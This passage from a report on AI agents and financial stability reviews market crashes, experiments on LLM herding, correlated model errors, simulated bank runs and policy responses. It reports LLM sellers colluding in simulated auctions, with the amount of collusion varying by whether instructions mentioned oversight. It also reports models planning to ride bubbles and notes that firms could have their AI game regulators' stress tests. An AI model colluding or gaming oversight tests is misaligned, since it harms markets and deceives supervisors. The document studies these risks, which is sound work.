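Portfolio insurance, which was popular in the United States in the 1980s, worked much like the five funds' limits. As share prices fell, a program issued instructions to sell stock index futures, which are contracts that gain or lose value with the market. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%, and selling by portfolio insurers added to the fall.

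Algorithmic trading, to which Danielsson and Uthemann attribute the crash, is probably not the full explanation. That month, 19 of the world's 23 main stock markets lost more than a fifth of their value, yet few investors outside the United States used portfolio insurance.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a clearer case of programs reacting to each other. According to US regulators, an investment firm used a program to sell $4.1 billion of index futures at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. The Dow fell almost 1,000 points before the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, and shares regained most of the loss that afternoon.

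Similar models can also cause trouble when the wider market is calm. In August 2007, several hedge funds whose computer models had picked many of the same shares lost heavily within days, apparently because one large fund sold and its losses spread to the others.

These episodes show that automated rules can make a fall in prices worse. They are weaker evidence about language models, because a language model can read the news, consider why a price has dropped and decide that it has dropped too far.

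### Whether language models follow the crowd

Hansen and Lee tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) by repeating an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals. Traders take turns buying or selling an asset of unknown value. Each gets a private hint about the value and can see the earlier trades. A trader herds by ignoring the hint and copying the others.

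The four language models acted on their private hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models set their hints aside because of earlier trades in up to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did this, they usually traded against the trend. If this carried over to real markets, replacing people with AI could make bubbles less likely.

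The models relied on their hints even when the earlier trades contained better information. When Hansen and Lee explained how to maximise profit, they followed the trades more often, though they still gave too much weight to their hints. A bank would probably give its trading agent similar guidance, so its agent might herd more than the models did in the main test.

The models also shared an odd weakness, making very few sensible decisions when the researchers used red for good news and green for bad. People might get confused too, but with these models the confusion would have the same cause in every firm that used them.

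Other experiments have given mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models usually kept prices close to an asset's true value and produced fewer booms and busts than people, but that their results were more alike than people's. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), models described plans to ride a bubble while it lasted. Prompts that discouraged particular biases made the bubbles much smaller, but a firm that profits from riding bubbles would have little reason to use such prompts.

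None of these experiments settles what would happen in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that nobody has yet tested the main assumption behind its warning about AI agents, that they herd more under stress.

### Misreading the same news

Agents can sell at the same time without copying one another if they misread the same news in the same way. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate hint, so their experiment couldn't detect this.

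Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for it by giving seven models 64 market scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's trades that pushed the price towards the asset's true value, and measured whether the remaining parts moved together. If σ² is the variance of that remainder for one model and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average over N models is:

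(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding more models shrinks only the first term. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so averaging over ten models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if the models were independent.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so Ross and colleagues conclude that using more suppliers wouldn't address the main cause. But the study lists only eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include just three pairs from the same company, which is too few to support that conclusion. In the much larger comparison of 71 models described earlier, more capable models shared more errors, and so did models from the same company.

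Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The true value of the asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value, so their similarity did no harm when their information was good.

In another version, every model received eight comments in every round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

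This is close to a worst case. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so some of the models may have just followed instructions. All the language models in a given market were the same model, no trader had a different source of news, and there was only one asset to trade. The result shows that false information can make traders that had steadied a market destabilise it, but not how often that would happen in a real market.

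### Simulated bank runs

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested more directly whether agents would run on a bank or stay. Fifteen copies of the same model played depositors at a bank that would survive if enough of them left their money in. They reported how likely they were to withdraw in each of 12 rounds. Withdrawals forced the bank to sell assets at a discount, which weakened it for everyone else.

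The bank failed in 27 of 35 runs, or 77%. In a similar game, where lenders chose whether to renew a company's loans, 83% of runs ended in default. The bank failed in every run with four of the seven models. With DeepSeek's model, the bank always survived but the company always defaulted.

The failure rates are weak evidence about real banks. Fu and colleagues deliberately set the finances near the point where a run was likely, and they describe the results as simulations, not forecasts. They had no human players for comparison. Their depositors couldn't talk to each other, and the game had no equivalent of the deposit insurance that makes many real customers less likely to run.

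One remedy let depositors form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, and bank failures fell from 77% to 26%. This worked better than having the bank pay depositors to stay, partly because the promised payments weakened the bank's finances. Coalitions helped most when many depositors joined early. The arrangement is similar to what Morgan did in 1907, except that software enforced the members' promises. Real banks would need a contract that their agents couldn't break, and would have to sign it before a panic began.

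### Collusion without an agreement

AI traders can also harm a market by cooperating with each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Dou and colleagues in which simulated traders learned by trial and error to react weakly to their information. This kept their joint profits high, though they never communicated and nobody had told them to collude. Prices then contained less information, and it became harder for others to trade.

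In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models acted as sellers in a simulated market and colluded more when they could message each other. How much they colluded also depended on the model and on whether the instructions mentioned oversight or urgency.

Collusion is a different problem from a crash, and simulated traders get many more chances to learn than real ones do. But regulators would struggle to prove an offence, because price-fixing law usually requires an agreement between firms, and the agents may collude without one.

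### Reasons to expect less trouble

AI agents should be compared with people, who herd a lot. People caused the run on Silicon Valley Bank and most other crises in history. An agent that bought shares at £87, before C's agent could sell, would have stopped the five funds' losses from spreading. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI could do this, but argue that it would stop doing so when the shock looked big enough to threaten the agent's owner.

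Firms also have different goals. A pension fund that won't need its money for 20 years can buy when a hedge fund has to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that investors with different goals may still make similar decisions if they get their view of risk from the same supplier. This is plausible, but the pension fund might agree with the hedge fund that the next month will be terrible and still buy.

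Similar agents may not share the same view of the market. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes research in which language models with identical instructions often made different assumptions about the market, particularly when the economic outlook was moderately uncertain. Such disagreement can also cause instability, but it makes everyone selling at once less likely.

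Few agents can trade alone so far, judging by the 2026 survey of UK firms. But even with a person in charge of each trade, thousands of people could sell together if they take the same advice. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models this risk among private investors who consult assistants built on a few language models. Every assistant in the paper's model follows the same steps with the same market data, so the similarity of their advice is largely an assumption.

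Exchanges can also halt trading, which would give the pension fund its hour to decide. The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have been enough. But a halt can make traders rush to sell before it begins. China introduced automatic halts in January 2016 and suspended them after they closed the stock market early on two of the first four days. Halts also work only on exchanges, so they don't stop a bank from calling in loans or a depositor from withdrawing money.

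### What authorities can do that firms cannot

According to PYMNTS, the Financial Stability Board's October 2026 guidance consists of 12 practices for individual firms. A firm could follow all 12 and still set off the chain of sales, because it can't see the other firms' limits. A central bank or regulator has the power to ask firms for those limits.

**Tracking shared suppliers.** In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board said AI could increase risk to the whole financial system, partly through dependence on a few suppliers and correlated markets, and asked authorities to collect better data. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest recording which AI each part of a bank uses, who made it and what data it learned from. They consider this most urgent for the treasury department, which manages the bank's cash and would lead any run.

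A list of suppliers may not show which systems will behave alike, because two models from different companies may share training data, and two copies of one model may behave differently with different instructions. The list is still worth keeping because it would show how many banks a faulty update could hit at once. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) proposes competition policy as one remedy. This would make banks less dependent on a single supplier, but their agents might still behave alike.

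An authority could use a computer to test firms' AI systems against one another. It would present each system with a given shock, add up the responses, work out the new price and repeat the test at that price. With the five funds, the first round would show that A sells at £95, the second that B sells at £91, and so on down to £75. The authority could then ask some of the funds to change their limits before any bad news arrived. The firms wouldn't have to hand over their data or explain how their models work.

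Firms could game the test, for example by having their AI predict disaster unless the central bank helps. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest asking many firms about the same event and varying the questions, which would make false answers easier to spot. The authority could also compare the answers with what each system did in the last real market fall. Thinking of the right scenario would be harder, since each crisis tends to start somewhere new. A language model may also answer a hypothetical question differently from how it would act with real money.

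**Running their own AI.** Authorities need a capable AI system to conduct these tests and try out responses during a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend pooling confidential data through federated learning, in which each authority trains a model on its own records and shares only the resulting settings. This is safer than sharing the records, although researchers have sometimes recovered training data from a finished model.

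An AI system used by supervisors would have too few past crises to learn from, and firms will adapt to whatever it measures. Authorities also have much less money for AI than the firms they supervise, so they would probably buy from the same suppliers. If a supervisor's model makes the same errors in interpreting news as the banks' models, the supervisor would not notice them.

**Releasing support automatically.** Central banks usually decide case by case whether to lend in an emergency, which is too slow if a run takes minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose lending that starts automatically when market prices reach a set level. If banks believe the promise, it might never cost anything, because it could prevent the run. The bank in the example runs when it puts the chance of a crisis above 10%. Knowing that help is certain could bring its estimate back below 10%, and the other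 banks could reason in the same way.

Lending would save a bank that sells because it is short of cash, but it wouldn't help fund C, which sells to stay within its limit. To stop C from selling, the central bank would have to buy enough shares to keep the price above £88, and the public would bear the loss if the company turned out to be worth less.

The best-known objection is moral hazard, where people take more risk because somebody else will pay for it. If the funds know that support begins at £88, they may borrow more and buy more shares beforehand. A trader who knows the trigger could also push the price down to set it off. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest requiring firms to pledge assets in advance and lending less than those assets are worth, so that the firms bear the first losses. That would limit abuse, but also the cash available to the weakest firms, which are the most likely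 to run.
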